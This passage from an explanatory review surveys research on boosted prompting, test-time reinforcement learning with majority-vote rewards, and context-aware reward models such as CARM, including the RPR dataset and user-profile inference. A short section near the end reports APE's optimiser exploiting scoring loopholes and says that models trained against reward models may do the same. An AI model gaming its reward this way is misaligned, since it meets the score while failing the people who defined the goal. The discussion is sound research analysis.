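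The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of prompts, contrary to Zhang and colleagues' claim that the method adds exponentially more computation. At 100 answers per question, it equals the self-consistency baseline. Train-time boosting does require extra computation to answer the training problems repeatedly. In PREFER, as in GEPA, a language model works out why a prompt failed on some examples and writes a new instruction. That instruction could correct a general misunderstanding more directly than eight worked examples.

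Pitis and colleagues assume that each prompt suits some of the problems, and they combine the prompts' answers by voting. They hope that prompts which don't suit a question will give different wrong answers and so be outvoted. *One Prompt is not Enough* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar assumption but sends each question to a single prompt. Its method groups the training examples by meaning, uses APE to propose instructions for each group, and matches a new question to the group it most resembles. Across 50 tasks, it beat six earlier methods in 81% of comparisons on average. It doesn't need to sample from every prompt, but if it sends a question to the wrong group, no other prompt can outvote a wrong answer.

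### Later work that trains the model

Recent work has applied similar ideas to training the models themselves. In *LLMBOOST*, Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a chain of models, each of which learns to correct the one before it. Each later model has access to its predecessor's internal calculations, and its training penalizes it for repeating the predecessor's wrong words. Two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B trained this way averaged 80.2% on four arithmetic tests, compared with 78.0% for a vote between two models and 77.5% for a single model. This method is closer to classical boosting than a set of prompts is, but it requires access to the models' internals. Chen and colleagues cite the classical boosting literature but not Pitis and colleagues.

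Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, is a closer parallel to test-time boosting. The model answers each unlabelled test question 64 times. Answers that match the majority get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so training makes the majority answer more likely. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model's average score was also higher than the original model's score with majority voting.

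Zuo and colleagues compare this with earlier work by Jiaxin Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on its own majority answers. Pitis and colleagues also credit that work, so the two methods are probably similar because both drew on it.

The training succeeded on AIME even though only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered. The most common answer made up just 16.6% of the total. Most wrong answers therefore differed from the majority answer, even when it was also wrong, and correctly received a reward of 0. Overall, 92% of the rewards were right. Boosted prompting lacks this protection because a wrong majority answer enters the prompt as a complete worked example.

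Majority votes can still teach a model the wrong thing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of a wrong vote. One is bad luck in a small sample, and the other is a model that favors the wrong answer to begin with. For a question with two possible answers, let $\rho$ be the probability that a single sample is correct. The probability that a vote among $m$ samples differs from the answer the model favors is at most

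$$\exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

More samples quickly make bad luck unlikely, but they also make a biased model more consistently wrong. If $\rho$ is 0.4, the wrong answer wins a vote among 101 samples at least 87% of the time. High agreement only shows that another vote would probably give the same result. In their experiments, standard test-time reinforcement learning cut the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on one set of mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%, and some other runs collapsed completely. Their own method updates more cautiously when agreement is low, which helps with unlucky samples but can't detect a wrong answer that most samples agree on.

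The majority answer is most likely to be wrong on hard problems. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority, so voting undervalues them. Li, Yue and Gao (2026), in *SelectTTRL*, train only on problems of intermediate difficulty, because easy problems leave little to learn and very hard ones tend to produce consistent wrong answers. Pitis and colleagues faced a similar trade-off in setting their threshold.

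Li and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty from a single response by measuring how closely the model's internal activity resembles a pattern associated with correct answers. Using agreement instead would require many samples per question. They train on the 35% of questions between the 25th and 60th percentiles of this score. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 43.3% after this training when it took the most likely word at each step, compared with 36.7% after training on every question. Averaged over 16 random samples, however, it scored 38.8% with the selected questions and 40.4% with all of them. Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the selected questions on both measures. Choosing questions of middling difficulty saved a good deal of computing but did not reliably produce a better model.

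## How do the prompting papers connect to Pitis's later work on preferences?

Both prompting papers depend on answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a single word. A request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza has no such answer. One user may want nutritional facts and another economics, and the request doesn't say which. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model should judge responses when the prompt only partly specifies what the user wants.

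Developers usually handle such requests by collecting human preferences. They show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a reward model whose scores predict those choices. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. But people often disagree about which response is better. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators as low as 65%, where random choices would give 50%.

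Pitis and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to missing context. A doctor and a patient may need different answers to the same medical question, and good advice on etiquette depends on where the user lives. An annotator who doesn't know the context has to guess it, and the reward model learns the guess along with the preference. They therefore settle the context first, then judge the responses within it. The context can be a criterion, a scenario or a user profile. They credit earlier researchers with the general idea, but when Pitis and colleagues began, no open dataset had preferences that depended strongly on context.

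### Splitting the error

Let the preference gap $\Delta$ be how much more the user values response A than response B. Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing A is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. With a gap of 0, the user chooses A 50% of the time, and with a gap of 1.0, 73% of the time.

Write $c$ for the true context, $\hat{c}$ for the context the system assumes, and $\hat{\Delta}$ for the reward model's estimate of the gap. Then

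$$\left|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}\right| \;\le\; \left|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c\right| + \left|\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}\right|$$

The total error is at most the error the model would make in the right context plus the amount its estimate changes when it assumes the wrong context.

Suppose a student needs the pizza essay for a nutrition class and prefers the nutritional version by 1.0. With the class as context, the reward model would estimate 0.8. Its estimate is instead based on a business competition and comes out at -0.2, so the wrong essay scores higher. Of the 1.2 error, 0.2 comes from judging and 1.0 from the wrong context, so asking the student what the essay is for would help more than a better judge would. The formula gives an upper limit on the error because the two parts can partly cancel. If the estimate in the wrong context were 1.1, the parts would add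 up to 0.5, but the actual error would be only 0.1.

Pitis and colleagues also give a version for cases where several contexts are possible. If $p_z$ is the true probability of context $z$ given the prompt, and $q_z$ is the system's estimate of it, the error is at most

$$\sum_z \Big( p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat{\Delta}_z| + |p_z - q_z|\,|\hat{\Delta}_z| \Big)$$

The first term is the judging error in each context, weighted by that context's probability, and the second is the error from misjudging those probabilities. Misjudging a context's probability matters little if the model scores the responses almost equally in that context.

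More detailed contexts make judging easier but are harder to infer. At one extreme there is no context to infer, and all the error comes from judging. At the other, the preferred response is stated in the context, so judging is trivial but finding the context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues expect a smooth trade-off in between. Whether splitting the task lowers the error depends on how well models judge once they have the right context. The formula can't settle this, because it holds for any choice of contexts.

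### Preferences that reverse

That question was hard to answer with existing data. On Preference Bench, a dataset that comes with criteria, the reward model UltraRM scored 91.0% with the criteria and 88.8% without them. Pitis and colleagues therefore built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset, in which each prompt has two responses and two contexts. Changing the context reverses the preference, so a model that ignores the context should score about 50%.

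For the pineapple essay, one criterion calls for verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the other for the effect on the food industry. One response covers vitamin C and the pizza's invention in Canada in the 1960s, and the other covers sales and supply chains. A second version of the dataset replaces the criteria with scenarios, in this case a student's project for a nutrition class and a student's entry in a business competition. The scenarios are meant to imply the criteria without stating them, so the model has to infer them.

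GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria, scenarios and responses, starting from 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. It then checked its own proposals, with instructions to reject most of them. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Pitis and colleagues judged 100 samples of each version without seeing the labels and agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. They acknowledge that making the preferences this clear made the test rather easy.

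### Do reward models use the context?

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model with 7 billion parameters, Mistral RM, on about 34,000 samples, of which some 20,000 came from RPR. The training took about eight hours on one graphics processor. They call the result Mistral CARM, for context-aware reward model. These are the accuracies with context, in percent:

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios |
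|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 98.5 | 96.2 |

CARM had trained on the same kind of GPT-4 examples that made up the test, which inflates its scores. A control experiment gives some idea of how much. When Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on other preference data, most of it with contexts but none from RPR, it scored 93.1% on criteria and 86.1% on scenarios. Its gain was a little over half of CARM's. CARM also raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset it had not trained on.

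On real human votes, the effect of fine-tuning depended on whether the context was written with knowledge of the vote. GPT-4 wrote a likely criterion for each vote in 1,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. When GPT-4 could see which response the person had chosen, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 85.9% to 90.9%. When it couldn't, accuracy went from 79.3% to 78.1%, a difference small enough to be noise. Better judging helped little unless the context was right, as the error formula would suggest.

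Some models ignored the context even when it was explicit. Pitis and colleagues added a criterion saying that the response should be nonsense and the rating random. A model that followed it would match the original preferences about half the time. On Preference Bench, Prometheus-2 still matched them 87.6% of the time and Mistral RM 80.8%, while CARM fell to 54.2% and GPT-4 Turbo matched 49.3%. GPT-4 Turbo's score may partly reflect ties, because it rated each response separately and the researchers broke ties at random, but the added criterion clearly changed its ratings.

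Llama 3 Instruct 70B matched the original preferences only 28.9% of the time. It may have followed the request for nonsense by rewarding worse responses, while ignoring the request for random ratings. Fine-tuning didn't fully solve the problem. When a criterion asked for bad responses, which should reverse the usual preference, CARM still agreed with the original Chatbot Arena votes 51.8% of the time.

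*RewardAnything* (2025) reports a similar weakness, finding that traditional reward models often struggle with explicitly stated principles outside their original training.

### Inferring a profile from choices

A criterion for every prompt would be a lot to ask of users, so Pitis and colleagues also tested whether one profile could cover many prompts. They created five profiles, each a paragraph about what a user likes, and had GPT-4 Turbo label the RPR test set as each user would. They then gave GPT-4 between 2 and 32 of a user's choices and asked it to write a profile. CARM used this inferred profile to predict the user's other choices. Its agreement with the labels, in percent:

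| Profile in CARM's prompt | Mean of five users | User 3 | User 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 31.3 | 53.0 |
| From 2 choices | 63.7 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| From 8 choices | 69.6 | 66.9 | 60.1 |
| From 32 choices | 76.2 | 76.4 | 60.5 |
| True profile | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.2 |

On average, 32 choices provided 85% of the benefit of the true profile. CARM's default judgments went against User 3's taste for stories and metaphors, so even two choices helped a great deal. User 5 wants practicality, privacy, cultural sensitivity, some humor and a good story. Even the true profile helped CARM less here, perhaps because it gives little guidance when those wishes conflict.

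GPT-4 wrote the "true" profiles with the same prompt it later used for inference, working from 20 comparisons whose winners the researchers had assigned at random. Pitis and colleagues then dropped profiles that gave inconsistent labels and kept five that differed enough from one another. The experiment shows that GPT-4 can recover a description in its own style from labels it produced itself. Real users may be less consistent and harder to describe. As Pitis and colleagues point out, all the RPR data is also synthetic, mostly English and limited to single-turn conversations.

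Longer profiles create another difficulty because most of their content is irrelevant to any one request. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave models about 200 statements of a user's values, drawn from answers to the World Values Survey, along with four style preferences. The best models chose the right response less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant preferences, accuracy exceeded 99%. This gap slightly overstates the benefit of removing irrelevant information, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly with the relevant preferences alone. Still, irrelevant information can keep a model from using the relevant information in its context.

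A simpler approach would skip the profile and put the user's past choices straight into the reward model's prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models trained this way by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the past choices. The swapped labels describe a user with opposite tastes, yet 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. Removing the examples sharply lowered training accuracy, so the models did use them, but they seem to have relied on clues such as the topics a user asked about. A written profile might avoid this problem by stating the preference outright. Pitis and colleagues didn't try reversing the choices behind their profiles, so their results don't show whether it does.

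### Profile inference and APE

The preference paper cites neither APE nor boosted prompting. Pitis's homepage leaves both out of its selected papers, the latest dated of which is the preference paper. The homepage does list *Report Cards*, a project with Keiran Paster and Jimmy Ba from the APE team and Michael R. Zhang from the boosting team, in which language models write summaries of another model's strengths and weaknesses. Pitis thus continued to work with members of both teams, but any link between the prompting methods and the preference work is a matter of interpretation.

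In Pitis's later work on preferences, profile inference is the closest match to APE. APE prompts a model with inputs and outputs to infer an instruction that would explain them. For profile inference, Pitis and colleagues show a model some choices and ask what kind of user would make them. Both methods produce plain English text that goes into another prompt and changes a model's behavior without changing its parameters.

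However, profile inference doesn't search over candidate profiles. GPT-4 groups the choices, drafts a profile, criticizes the draft and revises it, all in one reply. APE would sample many profiles, test how well each predicted the user's known choices, and keep the best. APE's experiments suggest that this could help, since selection found good instructions even on tasks where half the proposals were off topic. But it could also overfit, because many different profiles can explain a handful of choices.

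Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, add a selection step of this kind. From about 20 preference pairs, a model proposes principles that might explain the choices. Their software merges duplicates, tests the principles on held-out pairs, and ranks those that remain by accuracy and how often they apply. A second model turns the best ones into a prompt. These prompts won 69% to 71% of comparisons against direct preference optimization, which changes a model's parameters and here used around 1,000 pairs. The win rates are averages across seven datasets and varied with the model that proposed the principles.

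Those figures depend heavily on which language model acted as the judge. On general helpfulness, one judge preferred the prompt's responses 58% of the time and another only 29%. Krishnan and colleagues say their method struggles here because the dataset's preferences cover too many kinds of request for a short list of rules. The comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the selection step contributes.

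### What disagreement means

In boosted prompting, Pitis and colleagues take disagreement among a model's answers as a sign of uncertainty. If ten answers to a mathematics problem split seven to three, at least three are wrong, and a correct worked example could help. But ten annotators who split the same way over the pizza essays may all be right about what they would want, so settling their disagreement requires a fact about the user.

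The distinction isn't always clear. The disagreement over the AQUA item that contained no question also came from an incomplete prompt. A system that used boosting on open-ended requests would need to tell the two causes of disagreement apart. Otherwise it might put the majority's preference into the next prompt as though it were the correct answer.

Standard reward models have a similar weakness. Pitis and colleagues cite a finding that training on pairwise choices implicitly follows the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they win comparisons. Suppose 60% of users prefer essay A by a gap of 3, while 40% prefer essay B by a gap of 6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins about 57% of comparisons, so the reward model favors A. But the average gap is $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 6 = -0.6$, which favors B. If the system knows the context, it can give each group the essay that group prefers.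 If it has to choose one essay for everyone, separating the contexts at least lets developers decide whether to count wins or average the gaps. The preference paper describes these options but doesn't compare them in experiments.

### Choosing what to optimize

APE's worst results show what can happen when the score is wrong. On Rhymes, capitalizing a word counted as rhyming, and on TruthfulQA, refusing to answer counted as telling the truth. A reward model also produces a score, and a language model trained against it may find similar loopholes. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, Pitis surveyed how reward models can go wrong, under the headings of model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization.

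Writing the context in plain language makes part of the objective easier to check. Anyone who read APE's winning instruction for Rhymes could see the loophole, and a user could correct an inaccurate profile. This helps only if the reward model follows the text, and several models failed to follow the nonsense criterion.

Pitis's interest in objectives predates both prompting papers. His homepage lists a 2019 paper on whether the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, can represent every rational set of preferences. In an October 2024 interview with the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, he said his main research question had always been the same: "What objective function do we want AI to optimize for?" He also asked whose values should count, and with what weights. In his view, the objective should be an ideal that people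 are themselves trying to live up to, and human behavior is only a proxy for it. If he is right, even a reward model that perfectly predicted annotators' choices could represent the wrong objective.

Combining objectives can cause problems even when each is reasonable and everyone agrees on the weights. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) proves that an agent whose reward depends only on the current state and action can't, in general, combine objectives that discount the future at different rates and still meet some basic standards of rationality. In his example, a day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day's delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. Playing forever is worth 1.0 and working forever 3.0, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times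 3.0 = 3.2$. The agent therefore plays today, but it faces the same choice each day and ends up playing forever, the worst of these plans. Pitis solves this by letting the reward depend on what the agent has already done, which requires one extra parameter for each objective.
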